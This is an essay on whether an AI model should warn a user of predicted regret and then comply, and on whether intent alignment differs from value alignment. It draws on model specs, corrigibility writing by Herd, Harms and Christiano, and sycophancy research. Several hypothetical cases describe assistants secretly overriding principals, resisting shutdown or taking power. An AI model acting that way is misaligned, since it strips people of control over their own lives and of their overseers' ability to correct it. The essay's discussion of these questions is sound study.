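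Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after 10 to 15 minutes. In the better controlled of their two experiments with fractions, people who had just used GPT-5 solved 71% of the final problems without it, while those who had never had it solved 77%. Among the GPT-5 users, those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But people chose how to use the AI, so differences between them may explain part of the gap between these two groups.

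These results apply only partly to personal choices. Fractions have right answers, and the students were practising so that they could manage without help, whereas Ruth may have her assistant for the rest of her life. The people in these experiments also didn't have to work out what they wanted. Luettgau and colleagues studied personal advice, but they measured whether people followed it and how they felt, not whether they later made worse choices on their own.

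Two findings probably do carry over. First, people can lose ability without noticing, so Ruth's confidence that she could take her decisions back is weak evidence that she could. Second, the form of help matters. Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people a task of their own instead of having them check the AI's work. In one breast-screening study they cite, a radiologist and an AI read each scan separately, and either could refer the patient for more tests. Ruth could likewise write down what she wants, and why, before she looks at the assistant's forecast. She would keep practising, and she would see any difference between the two.

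### When the handover would be valid

Suppose Ruth says, "Decide about the job and the house for me, and don't ask me again." The assistant intends to decline the job and keep the house because it predicts she would regret doing otherwise. Her consent should be limited in scope, she should be able to withdraw it, and she should understand the assistant's influence when she gives it.

The assistant's authority is revocable if Ruth can withdraw it before the assistant uses it. The assistant may still take steps it can't undo, since otherwise nobody could delegate the sale of a house. Keeping the house easily meets this condition because she can still sell it next month. Declining the job meets it only if she knows when the assistant will send the refusal. She asked the assistant not to ask her again, but it can still tell her that it will reply to the company at ten o'clock.

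To make an informed choice, she needs to know what led her to hand the decision over. After a long day, she might hand it over if asked "Shall I take this off your hands?" but keep it if asked "Would you rather decide this yourself?" She should also know which way the assistant is leaning. If she hears that it will turn the job down and answers, "Then I'll decide myself", she wanted its agreement more than its judgment. Some people hand over a choice because thinking about it is painful, so she may prefer not to hear which way it is leaning. Even then, she should know that the assistant is trying to spare her regret, and that this aim may count against her old wish to live abroad.

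Her instruction covers only one job and one house, but it also lets the assistant decide which of her aims comes first, and that is the part of her autonomy that would be hardest to recover. She could instead say, "I want to live abroad before I'm fifty, and I don't want to end up poor. Work out the rest." The assistant might then accept the job, rent out the house and choose the dates, and its knowledge of her would help at every step. A competent adult can still give the broader instruction if she understands it, but the assistant should check that she means it.

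She also has to give the consent herself. An assistant that can predict all her reactions may correctly predict that she would say "You decide" if it asked her at the right moment. But in the original case she has told it to sell the house, and predicting that she could have been led to delegate the decision doesn't give it permission to keep the house.

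## Should the assistant voice predicted regret and then comply?

Ruth's assistant can tell her what it expects and then do as she asks, even without permission to decide for her. People hope for much the same from a good friend, but a machine needs a more exact rule because a friend is seldom right nine times in ten and usually can't sell the house.

The assistant first considers how Ruth would react if it did what she asked. Usually it expects her to be happy with the result, so it goes ahead. If it expects her to regret the request, it checks for an ordinary misunderstanding that one plain question would clear up, as with the traveller whose cheapest flight had a terrible layover. If it still predicts regret serious enough to matter, it tells her once what it predicts, how confident it is and why, and offers an alternative or a short delay. Then she decides, and it carries out her decision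 as well as it can.

In Ruth's case, it might tell her:

"I can accept the Singapore job and put the house on the market tonight, but I think there's about a 90% chance you'll regret it within a year. My forecasts about you at that confidence have come true about nine times in ten, but none of them was about moving abroad. I'm basing this one partly on your last three long trips, which you cut short, and partly on what other people who moved alone in their forties wrote afterwards. I don't know whether you'd also regret staying, or how much having lived abroad once matters to you. You could take the job and rent out the house for a year, or I could accept the job now and wait until morning to list the house. If you still want both done tonight, I'll do them."

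The grounds matter as much as the number because Ruth can check them. If she cut those trips short because her mother was ill, she can say so, and the assistant should lower its forecast. The last sentence matters too, because it makes clear that she doesn't have to win an argument before the assistant complies. If the assistant kept asking for better reasons until it was satisfied, it would be vetoing her choice.

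Complying also means doing the job properly, so the asking price has to be one that somebody might pay.

### What developers ask of their models

The two developers that publish the most detailed rules for their models have both adopted something close to this norm. Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and treats it as the final authority on how its model Claude should behave. It asks Claude to act as a conscientious professional would, which includes pointing out when a plan looks mistaken but respecting the principal's final decision, even if Claude would choose differently. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Anthropic also counts needless caveats and unrequested lectures as failures, so Claude shouldn't warn people about everything.

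Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should look for ways to keep working on a long task, because stopping to ask wastes time, but a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive, irreversible step.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which the company revised on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it has organised the rules around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

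*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage from the new Spec in which OpenAI describes two risks. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in situations its user didn't foresee, while a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made."

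Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. The angry email has this weakness. Hardly anyone would object to a quick check, because anger usually passes by morning and the email can wait. Ruth's case is harder because her wish to live abroad has lasted for decades, and a warning might talk her out of something she would have been glad to do. OpenAI's guidance is to raise such considerations "when appropriate", which leaves that judgment to the model.

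OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. According to Mowshowitz, the principle that models should control and communicate side effects used to bind every user, but users can now explicitly override it. He regrets the change, but it fits the rest of the norm, because a person who is allowed to ignore a warning should presumably be able to switch off some warnings in advance.

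### How models behave

Published rules describe how a company wants its models to behave. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points out that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and that people can find out how closely they follow it only by using them. Anthropic admits something similar about Claude.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) is the most relevant test. It covers six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and not manipulating the user's values. Language models wrote the users' messages and graded the replies. Support for users' agency was generally low to moderate, varied considerably between developers and didn't consistently increase with model capability. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but were the worst at avoiding value manipulation.

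Anthropic's mixed result matters for regret warnings because a model can leave a decision to Ruth and still press her to care more about her friends and less about adventure. The warning above is meant to avoid this by predicting her reaction without telling her what to value. But *HumanAgencyBench* grades replies to users' messages, so it can't show whether a model that gives a warning then carries out the instruction in full. The models it tested are also more than a year old.

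Other research suggests that models tend to agree with people rather than warn them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering model more highly and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings could easily teach it to stop warning people.

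A direct test of the norm would give a model an instruction, strong evidence that the user will regret it, and the tools to carry it out. Graders could then check whether the model warned the user, stopped after one warning, and carried out the instruction. The test should also include instructions that nobody is likely to regret, because otherwise a model that warned every user would look perfect.

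### What doctors and lawyers do

Doctors and lawyers have worked under similar rules for decades. In medicine, the relevant idea is informed refusal. Rena Truman repeatedly declined a Pap smear, a test for cervical cancer, and her doctor never explained the danger of going without one. She died of the disease at 30. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the California Supreme Court held that when a patient declines a recommended test, the doctor must explain the risks of declining that a reasonable person would consider important to the decision. The patient may still decline after hearing those risks.

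But Ruth wants something done, so a lawyer's position is closer to her assistant's. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most American states base their own rules, lawyers must give candid advice and explain matters well enough for clients to make informed decisions. They must then abide by the client's decision on whether to settle. Suppose a former employer offers a client $60,000, and her lawyer is confident that a court would award $100,000. If the client hears this and still wants to settle because she can't face a trial, the lawyer must accept the offer.

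A lawyer who fundamentally disagrees with a client's course of action may withdraw, though sometimes only with a court's permission. Under the commentary to the rules, lawyers ordinarily have no duty to give advice a client has indicated is unwanted, but they may raise something when that appears to be in the client's interest. An assistant could do the same. If Ruth tells it that she doesn't want forecasts about her feelings, it should normally not offer them, but it might still ask whether she wants an exception for the house.

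However, a lawyer doesn't claim to know better than the client how much she dreads a trial. Ruth's assistant does make that kind of claim, so it has a reason to explain its evidence and admit what it doesn't know.

### When a warning is worth giving

If a warning can do harm, the assistant needs to know when to speak. Let r be the chance that Ruth will regret her decision. If she would regret it, a warning has a chance m of changing her mind and saving her a loss L. If she wouldn't regret it, the warning has a chance w of putting her off anyway, at a loss D. The interruption itself costs c. A warning does more good than harm when

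r × m × L > (1 − r) × w × D + c.

Suppose L is 100, m is 0.3, D is 50, w is 0.1 and c is 2.

| Chance of regret | Expected benefit of warning | Expected cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 6.5 | Stay silent |
| 20% | 6 | 6 | Either |
| 80% | 24 | 3 | Warn |
| 90% | 27 | 2.5 | Warn |

On these figures, the assistant should speak whenever the chance of regret is above 20%. At 90%, warning Ruth is clearly right. It would still be right if half the people who regret going would have regretted staying just as much. That would halve the average loss avoided to 50 and the benefit to 13.5, still far above 2.5.

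The stakes matter as much as the probability. For a choice of restaurant, L might be 2 and D might be 1. Even at a 90% chance of regret, the benefit of a warning would be only 0.54 and the downside about 2, so the assistant should book the table without comment.

The rule ignores that a forecast can help someone prepare even if it doesn't change her decision. If Ruth is certain to go whatever she hears, m is 0 and under the formula the assistant should stay silent. But she might still want the forecast, to negotiate two paid flights home or arrange for a friend to visit in February. The duty in *Truman v. Thomas* doesn't depend on whether the patient would have changed her mind. For a decision as large as emigrating, an assistant should therefore tell its principal about a serious risk even when it expects her not to change her mind, unless she has asked it not to.

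The assistant will also find it hard to learn the right values of m and w, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the people who changed their minds. Suppose it correctly tells 100 people that they each have an 80% chance of regretting a move. Of the 80 who would regret it, 24 change their minds, as do 2 of the other 20. That leaves 74 people who move, and 56 of them (76%) regret it, so the 80% forecasts look slightly too high even though they were perfectly calibrated. Nobody can tell from these outcomes that the warning also stopped two people from making a move they would have been glad of.

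### When a warning works as a command

If Ruth believes her assistant is nearly always right about her, she may hear "I think you'll regret this" as an order. The assistant would then comply with her decision, but by voicing its forecast it would in effect have made that decision for her.

Many people already use AI in a way that makes this likely. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how often people treat language models as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. In 68,000 prompts from public datasets, this became more common between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. The researchers also analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 people had donated from their own histories. These people were often unaware that they used AI this way and expressed dissatisfaction when they saw the analysis. Ruth might therefore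 sincerely insist that she only consults her assistant while doing whatever it recommends.

The warning rule can partly account for this. If every warning makes people turn back, m and w are both 1. With the other figures unchanged, the assistant should then speak only if the chance of regret is above about 35%, instead of 20%. At 30%, a warning would have an expected benefit of 30 and an expected harm of 37. So an assistant whose principal always obeys it should warn her less readily, because its mistaken warnings do more damage.

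This adjustment doesn't fully answer the objection because the formula, like the off-switch game, measures how things turn out and not who decided. For Ruth, at 90%, the benefit of warning rises from 27 to 90 if she always obeys, so her obedience counts as a large gain.

A better reply is to find out whether Ruth is responding to the evidence. If she turns back as often after hearing of a 30% risk as a 90% risk, she is probably reacting to the objection itself. The assistant could then give her its reasons first, and the risk estimate only if she asks. If someone can't hear any forecast without obeying it, giving only the reasons may be better.

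By staying silent, the assistant would hide from Ruth a reason to stay, which wouldn't make her freer in any useful sense. If she learned a year later that it had been 90% sure she would regret selling her parents' house, she could fairly complain that it hadn't told her.

### Nagging and silence

Warnings lose their effect when people get too many of them. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts from hospital software that warns about dangerous prescriptions. Some of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so ignoring them was reasonable, but a doctor who has learned to click past alerts may also miss one that matters. A company that fears lawsuits has a motive to make its assistant warn people about everything, because it can then point to the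 warning if something goes wrong.

The rule explains why the assistant should normally speak only once. Suppose Ruth has heard the forecast and still wants to go. Hearing it again may have only a 2% chance of changing her mind. Even if her chance of regret is still 90%, a second warning would be worth 0.9 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.8, which is less than the burden of interrupting her. If the company then announces that it will close its Singapore office next spring, the assistant has something new to tell her and should speak again.

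An assistant that warns people only about serious risks also gives them information when it stays silent. Suppose half of Ruth's big decisions carry a 5% chance of regret and the other half carry a 60% chance, and she knows that the assistant warns her about every decision of the second kind and no others. Before it responds, she should put her chance of regretting a decision at 32.5%. If it gives no warning, she should lower that to 5%.

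This is fine if the reassurance is justified, but not if the assistant is silent because it has no forecast. Ruth has never emigrated, and an assistant with less evidence might be unable to usefully predict how she would feel about her move, yet she could take its silence for approval. On major decisions, it should tell her when it can't predict her reaction, and it should tell her in advance roughly what level of risk will make it speak. If she has opted out of forecasts altogether, it has to stay silent whatever it predicts, so she can learn nothing from its silence.

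### Acts that can't be undone

The most serious objection is that a warning may not be enough. Consider a widow who, a week after her husband's funeral, tells her assistant to delete every photograph and letter she has from him. No other copies exist. The assistant is 95% sure she will be heartbroken about it within a year. It tells her so and offers to move everything somewhere she won't come across it. She replies that she understands and wants it all gone tonight.

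Following the norm here seems cruel, and many people would want a friend in the assistant's position to secretly keep the files. But she would believe the letters were gone when they weren't, and she could never again trust the assistant to delete anything. An open delay is much better. The assistant could tell her that it will delete everything in a month, or sooner if she asks. If she does nothing, she has that month to change her mind, and she can end the delay with one sentence.

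If she does end it, the norm requires the assistant to delete the files, and she may well be miserable about it later. A defender of the norm has to accept some results like this. The alternative is to let assistants refuse whenever the predicted regret is bad enough, which would leave them to judge both how likely the regret is and how bad it would be. The predicted regret over Ruth's house might easily be bad enough for an assistant to refuse.

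The case for compliance is weaker when the person could die or may not understand what they are doing. If a man tells his assistant to send his savings to a woman he has met only online, and the assistant has strong evidence that she is a fraudster, he probably misunderstands what he is choosing. The assistant can openly decline to make the transfer and urge him to ring his bank. If someone seems about to kill themselves, it would be gravely wrong for the assistant to give a warning and then comply. Anthropic's general preference for autonomy leaves room for such exceptions. In both cases, the assistant has a reason to step in beyond expecting the person to regret their choice.

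Ruth's sale is less serious than any of these, but it is still hard to undo. Putting the house on the market tonight commits her to little, because she can withdraw it next week. The step she can't reverse is signing a contract with a buyer, which may be weeks away. Just before she signs, the assistant should tell her that she won't be able to back out afterward, and ask whether to go ahead. It needn't repeat its forecast, since she has already heard it. If she says yes, it should send the contract.

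## Does "doing what the principal wants" still mean anything distinct?

When Ruth says yes to the contract, her assistant sends it because she told it to. A critic could say instead that the assistant knows Ruth cares about running her own life, and it sent the contract because that best served her values. On this account, the assistant was pursuing what Ruth considers good all along, and obeying her was just part of doing so.

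If the critic is right, good enough assistants will erase the distinction between intent alignment (trying to do what the principal wants) and value alignment (pursuing what is good by some set of values). The two clearly differ when the values belong to someone else. An assistant aligned with humanity's values might sell Ruth's house and give the money to a malaria charity. The difference is much harder to see when the values are Ruth's own.

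### The collapse argument

The critic's case has four steps.

1. A superhuman assistant can predict Ruth's informed preferences.
2. It can't avoid influencing what she wants, so to avoid manipulating her it needs a standard for what she should end up wanting.
3. That standard is her own values, since any other would be somebody else's.
4. An assistant that truly serves her is therefore already acting on values it has learned.

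Stuart Armstrong drew this conclusion from his valet cases in *The limits of corrigibility*. Once an AI has worked out human values, he wrote, "corrigibility adds little to the mix", and he asked why its designers shouldn't have it maximise those values directly. He allowed that the AI might not need every detail, since it could know that a person ought to value whatever is in a certain safe without knowing the contents, or it could aim for any outcome within an acceptable range. But he thought it would still have to do almost all the work of establishing what people value. He expected weaker forms of corrigibility to be useful as "training wheels" while people were building such an AI.

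*Intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary instructions. Every instruction in a human language is ambiguous, and so is any clarification, so at some point the AI has to use its own judgment. It also has to settle conflicts between instructions and distinguish what someone wants in the moment from what they would endorse on reflection. Unless the AI does all this well, it will eventually do something the person didn't want. But doing it well would in effect mean carrying out the person's "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

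The AI safety researcher Seth Herd defends the distinction in *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* (2024). A reader replied with much the same objection. The reader thought the two targets lay on a continuum, because an AI that follows people's intentions ends up serving their deep, long-term values if developers keep adding common sense to it.

These objections are right about interpretation. "Sell the house" leaves the price, the agent and the date open, so the assistant has to decide them using what it knows about Ruth. But whether she wants to sell isn't open, because she confirmed the instruction after hearing the forecast. More common sense would help the assistant understand what she means, but it wouldn't lead the assistant to conclude that she doesn't want to sell.

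Another problem with the collapse argument is that an assistant can know Ruth's values without acting on them. A diplomatic interpreter has to understand a minister's position well enough to notice when a phrase would misrepresent it, but the interpreter's job isn't to advance that position. Avoiding manipulation may also require less knowledge than the argument assumes. To find a fair question about the house, the assistant had to predict how Ruth would answer if, on reflection, she would want to sell it and how she would answer if she would want to keep it, but it didn't have to know which was true.

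Still, two assistants with different aims might always act the same way, and then the distinction would hardly be worth keeping. To find out, we can suppose both have perfect forecasts and look for a case where they act differently.

Suppose the 90% forecast becomes a certainty, and that Ruth would keep the house if she were fully informed. (Her regret alone wouldn't show this.) A value-aligned assistant does whatever is best by her values, including any value she places on making her own decisions. An intent-aligned assistant tries to do what she wants, and there are five proposals for what could make it act differently from the value-aligned one.

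### Aiming at "whatever Ruth wants"

Paul Christiano reads "what H wants" de dicto, so he would count a shopper who tries to buy whatever Ruth wants as aligned, even if the shopper mistakenly buys apples when she wants oranges. Another shopper knows nothing about her tastes and buys oranges because he thinks everyone should eat them. He is trying to get what she wants only de re, meaning that he is trying to get oranges and oranges happen to be what she wants.

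The de dicto reading allows for honest mistakes about what someone wants. This allowance makes no difference for an assistant that predicts perfectly, because it makes no such mistakes.

The two shoppers also differ if Ruth changes. If she stops liking oranges, the shopper who aims at whatever she wants will buy something else, while the orange enthusiast will keep buying oranges. Her values could change too. Suppose an engineer copies her values into an assistant before she leaves for Singapore, and after two years there she cares more about being near old friends. An assistant that pursues the copied values will urge her to stay, while one that pursues whatever she values now will book her flight home, even if both foresaw the change.

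But that case only shows the difference between a goal that changes as Ruth does and one that stays fixed. Designers could also give a value-aligned assistant a de dicto goal, such as "pursue whatever Ruth's values are", and it would book the flight too. If "what Ruth wants" means what she would want after long reflection, as Christiano usually intends, the de dicto reading alone gives an intent-aligned assistant no reason to act differently from a value-aligned one.

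Christiano himself thought the difference lay in whether an AI is committed to leaving the person in control. In a discussion with Wei Dai, he imagined an AI that successfully optimised an indirect definition of his long-term values. It would probably take power away from him in the short term so that it could expand faster and keep him safer. He called such an AI aligned but not corrigible. It lacked the commitment to leaving him in control that most people would want their assistants to have.

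### The wish to be asked and obeyed

Ruth wants to sell the house. She also wants her assistant to do as she says, which is a second-order wish about how the assistant treats her other wishes. An assistant that left out this wish would predict her badly, so a value-aligned assistant has to count it.

Suppose keeping the house would be better for Ruth by 40 points, on a scale that measures everything she cares about except being overruled. What the two assistants do depends on how much she minds being overruled.

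| How much Ruth minds being overruled | Value-aligned assistant | Assistant that does as she says |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, and she has told it to overrule her when it knows better | Keeps the house | Keeps the house |
| 10 points | Keeps the house | Sells the house |
| 60 points | Sells the house | Sells the house |

If Ruth doesn't care about being obeyed and has said so, she has delegated the decision, and both assistants keep the house. If she cares a great deal, both sell it. The assistants differ when she minds being overruled, but less than she would mind losing the house. Her wish to be obeyed can't explain why an assistant should sell in that case, because losing the house would matter more to her.

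So the wish to be obeyed explains why the two kinds of assistant would often look alike, but it doesn't separate them by itself. The wish can also change over time. Suppose Ruth's objection to being overruled weighs 60 points tonight, and the assistant foresees that it will fall to 10 by next summer, when she will be tired of making decisions and will say she wishes it had ignored her about the house. A value-aligned assistant that judges tonight's act by tonight's values sells the house. One that judges by next summer's values, or adds up her wishes over the rest of her life, keeps it, because one evening's wish to be obeyed counts for little against thirty years of not caring.

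An assistant that does what Ruth wants now would sell, whatever she will think next summer. When Dai asked whether a corrigible AI should answer to the original user or the current one, Christiano replied "definitely current user". On that answer, the assistant should follow Ruth's wish until she drops it, even if it predicts that she will. This case therefore distinguishes doing what Ruth wants from acting on her values, but only if a value-aligned assistant would let her later values count tonight.

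It matters why Ruth will drop her wish to be obeyed. If she will drop it because the override turns out well and wins her over, the assistant would be relying on permission that it had yet to create. If she would drop it anyway after careful thought, the forecast is some evidence of her informed preferences. But the assistant can share that forecast too, and Ruth might reply that she still cares about being obeyed tonight, even if she won't by next summer.

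### A right that doesn't depend on being correct

On Daniel Groll's account of authority, Ruth's order settles what happens to her house whether or not she is right. An assistant that respected that authority would sell the house even when being overruled would bother her by only 10 points, so it would act differently from the value-aligned assistant in the middle row of the table.

A defender of the collapse argument can reply by counting the right as one of the assistant's values. If an assistant gives enough weight to the value "Ruth decides about Ruth's house", it will sell in that case as well. Anyone can rewrite a rule of obedience as a value in this way, so the two assistants again seem to be the same.

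A different case shows that the rewriting leaves out whose decision it is. Suppose the assistant knows that Ruth's manager in Singapore will force five major decisions on her, and that nothing it can tell her will make her believe this or help her resist him. If it secretly lets the job offer lapse, it will overrule her once but prevent him from overruling her five times. An assistant that treats her self-direction as a good to be maximized lets the offer lapse. Giving self-direction more weight only strengthens its reason to do so, because five violations outweigh one at any weight. An assistant that sees the decision as hers tells her what it expects of the manager and then accepts the job for her.

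The defender could revise the value once more, to something like "this assistant does not overrule Ruth tonight", and the two assistants would then act alike. But that would be an odd item on a list of Ruth's values, because it describes the assistant's position in relation to her rather than how her life should go. The defender can maintain that authority reduces to values here only by stretching the word "values" to include authority.

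We can't settle whether Ruth has such a right by making better predictions, because it is a question about authority. If she does, intent alignment can mean something different from value alignment, even for an assistant that never makes a mistake.

### Following instructions as the goal

Engineers could also build the difference into an AI directly. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd proposed in 2024 that the central goal of the first AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or AIs with broad abilities at or above human level) should be to follow instructions. Such an AI would learn what people mean by what they say, rather than learn what they want and then do it. Herd calls the approach "do what I mean and check", because the AI confirms that it has understood before doing anything major.

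He models the assistant on a good employee. Even if the employee is quite certain that the boss, deep down, wants a vacation, the employee won't arrange cover for the next month without asking, because the boss would probably dislike someone else making that decision. If the boss says no, the employee drops the idea. A value-aligned assistant that was equally certain might book the vacation if the boss's irritation would be small and the benefit large.

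Herd describes the AI's goal as "a pointer to someone else's goals". He says no human is like this, but it seems coherent for a machine to want only what someone else wants.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned what such a pointer would point to. If an AI obeys instructions because they are strong evidence of what a person wants, then an entry in that person's diary is evidence too. Suppose Ruth wrote in hers last night that she hopes somebody will stop her. An assistant that aims at her wants might refuse to sell the house because of that entry, while one that aims at her instructions might ask her about it, if she lets it read her diary, but would sell if she repeated the order. Harms worried that an AI confident of knowing someone's desires better than they do might not even shut down when told to. His objection shows that "doing what the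 principal wants" stays distinct only if an instruction carries weight beyond its value as evidence of the person's wants.

Herd wants the AI's goal to be doing what its principal has told it, would tell it now and will tell it in the future. Ruth's assistant predicts her perfectly, so it knows that next year she will say, "Get my house back." If that future order counts tonight, the assistant has a reason to keep the house, and the collapse argument succeeds after all.

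Herd examined related problems in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025). An AI whose only goal is to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to stop anyone from changing that instruction. If it was sent to fetch coffee, a new order would keep it from finishing the errand. An AI whose main goal is to follow the next instruction has a reason to resist being shut down, because it can't follow instructions while it is off. Herd tentatively suggests ranking the AI's goals: first shut down when told to, then stay open to new instructions, then carry out the latest one. He admits that this feels like a "clumsy hack".

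The list would help Ruth only if "open" is read narrowly, to mean that she can reach the assistant and redirect it at any time. "Open" can't also mean that the assistant must keep every order she might ever give possible to carry out, because then it could never spend her money. On the narrow reading, an order she gives next year doesn't bind the assistant until then, so it sells the house tonight.

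In a comment on *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, Herd accepted that long-term intent alignment makes little sense, because people have few long-term intentions. He means the more modest goal of following instructions as the person intended them. The essay's author replied that even this takes deep understanding. If a disgruntled programmer hijacks the channel that carries the orders, the AI has to distinguish whoever controls the channel from the people it really serves. Similarly, if a thief uses Ruth's phone to order the sale, her assistant needs to know her well enough to become suspicious. But it would use that knowledge to work out who is speaking, which it can do without judging whether the sale is a good idea.

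### An assistant with no other goal

Harms set out his own proposal, "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST), in *0. CAST* (2024) and the essays that follow it. He thinks obedience, caution, openness and a willingness to be shut down all come from one simple aim, to help the principal find and fix the AI's flaws and mistakes. He thinks this should be the AI's only basic goal, because any other goal, however good, could give it a reason to resist correction. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) apply the idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's assistants. They propose giving designated people the power to guide, correct and control such a model instead of building in fixed values. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in October 2025, Harms argued that a safe AI should have no views about how the world ought to be.

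Supporters can easily turn "doing what the principal wants" back into value alignment. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), a sympathetic summary, describes the aim as doing something like what "a fully informed version of the user would want". By assumption, a fully informed Ruth would keep the house, so an assistant built to that description would refuse to sell it.

Harms rejects this reading. In his example, an assistant whose principal gets drunk every Friday has discovered a drug that would end the principal's desire for alcohol. It expects him to refuse the drug if asked, but to think the change was for the better if he were given it secretly. It offers him the drug and accepts his refusal. A value-aligned assistant with the same forecasts could well decide to drug him secretly.

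In another of his examples, which involves no deception, Harms wants on Monday to become someone who will want to exercise on Tuesday, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons to bring this about. If his mistrust is unjustified, an AI that served his underlying wish might make the change anyway. Harms thinks a corrigible AI should instead follow his instructions.

The difference in behaviour is clear in both examples, but part of Harms's reason for it is temporary. He wants the assistant to hold back partly because it may have flaws it can't see. If everyone knew it had none, this reason would no longer apply, and the assistant would hold back only because designers had built it to leave power in the principal's hands.

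No one has shown that CAST works, either. Harms has added a note to his overview saying that his attempt to define corrigibility mathematically "failed catastrophically". He also later found flaws in his argument for hoping that a nearly corrigible AI would help people make it more corrigible. When Wiblin interviewed him, essentially nobody had tested the approach in practice.

A purely obedient assistant would sometimes behave worse than a value-aligned one. Suppose Ruth orders her assistant to hide the leaking roof from the buyer, and it knows that she will be ashamed of this by spring. An assistant that served her values would refuse, while one whose only goal was to follow instructions would warn her and then hide the leak. Harms accepts that his design produces amoral agents that are very open to misuse. Developers currently train models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful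 ones, so a current model should refuse Ruth's order. Herd worries that combining these goals makes models unpredictable, because an AI that can remember and reason about its goals may settle conflicts between them in ways its developers didn't foresee.

### A safeguard or a permanent difference?

Someone who regards the distinction as a safeguard for the development period can accept all these cases. They can point out that when Ruth minds being overruled by only 10 points, the obedient assistant does worse by her own values, because the two assistants act differently only when obeying leaves her worse off on balance. Obedience is worth that loss while an assistant may have learned her values wrongly, its maker may have other motives, and nobody can check. Once those doubts are gone, an assistant that sells the house knowingly gives Ruth a life she would reject if she could see both lives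 clearly, and it is hard to say who benefits.

Herd largely takes this side, although he has done much to keep the two targets distinct. He writes in *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* that value alignment is better "almost by definition", and in his later essay he treats intent alignment as a stepping stone towards it. He recommends instruction-following for now because it is easier to achieve and lets people correct mistakes. He also fears what people will do with powerful machines that obey them, so he would consider permanent obedience dangerous in itself.

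On the other side, someone can hold that the difference is permanent because it concerns who decides, and so would remain even if the assistant's forecasts were never wrong. Ruth ordered the sale of the house, and the version of her who would keep it is only a prediction. If the assistant acts for that predicted Ruth, nothing the real one says can bind it. When she tells it to stop, it will stop only if stopping is best for her. It treats her words as evidence about her, much as a doctor treats a temperature reading, rather than as instructions. She may well have a better life this way, but she is no longer running it.

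The two sides disagree about whether the difference matters once machines are reliable. Both can accept that it exists if an instruction has some force of its own. If Ruth's orders matter only as evidence or as wishes to weigh, the collapse argument is correct.

In practice, the difference would be hard to see. Suppose Ruth gives her assistant 20,000 instructions in ten years, and only 20 of them conflict with her values on balance. The two kinds of assistant would behave identically 99.9% of the time, so even after a decade of excellent service she wouldn't know which kind she had. Engineers could find out by giving a copy of the assistant a false forecast that some harmless order would make Ruth unhappy, then seeing whether the copy still carried out the order after warning her.

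Even people who see obedience as a temporary measure need the distinction, because somebody has to decide when the assistant is good enough to stop obeying. If Ruth decides, she has delegated her choices and can take them back, but an assistant that makes the decision itself, because it correctly predicts that she would be better off, has overridden her on who runs her life.
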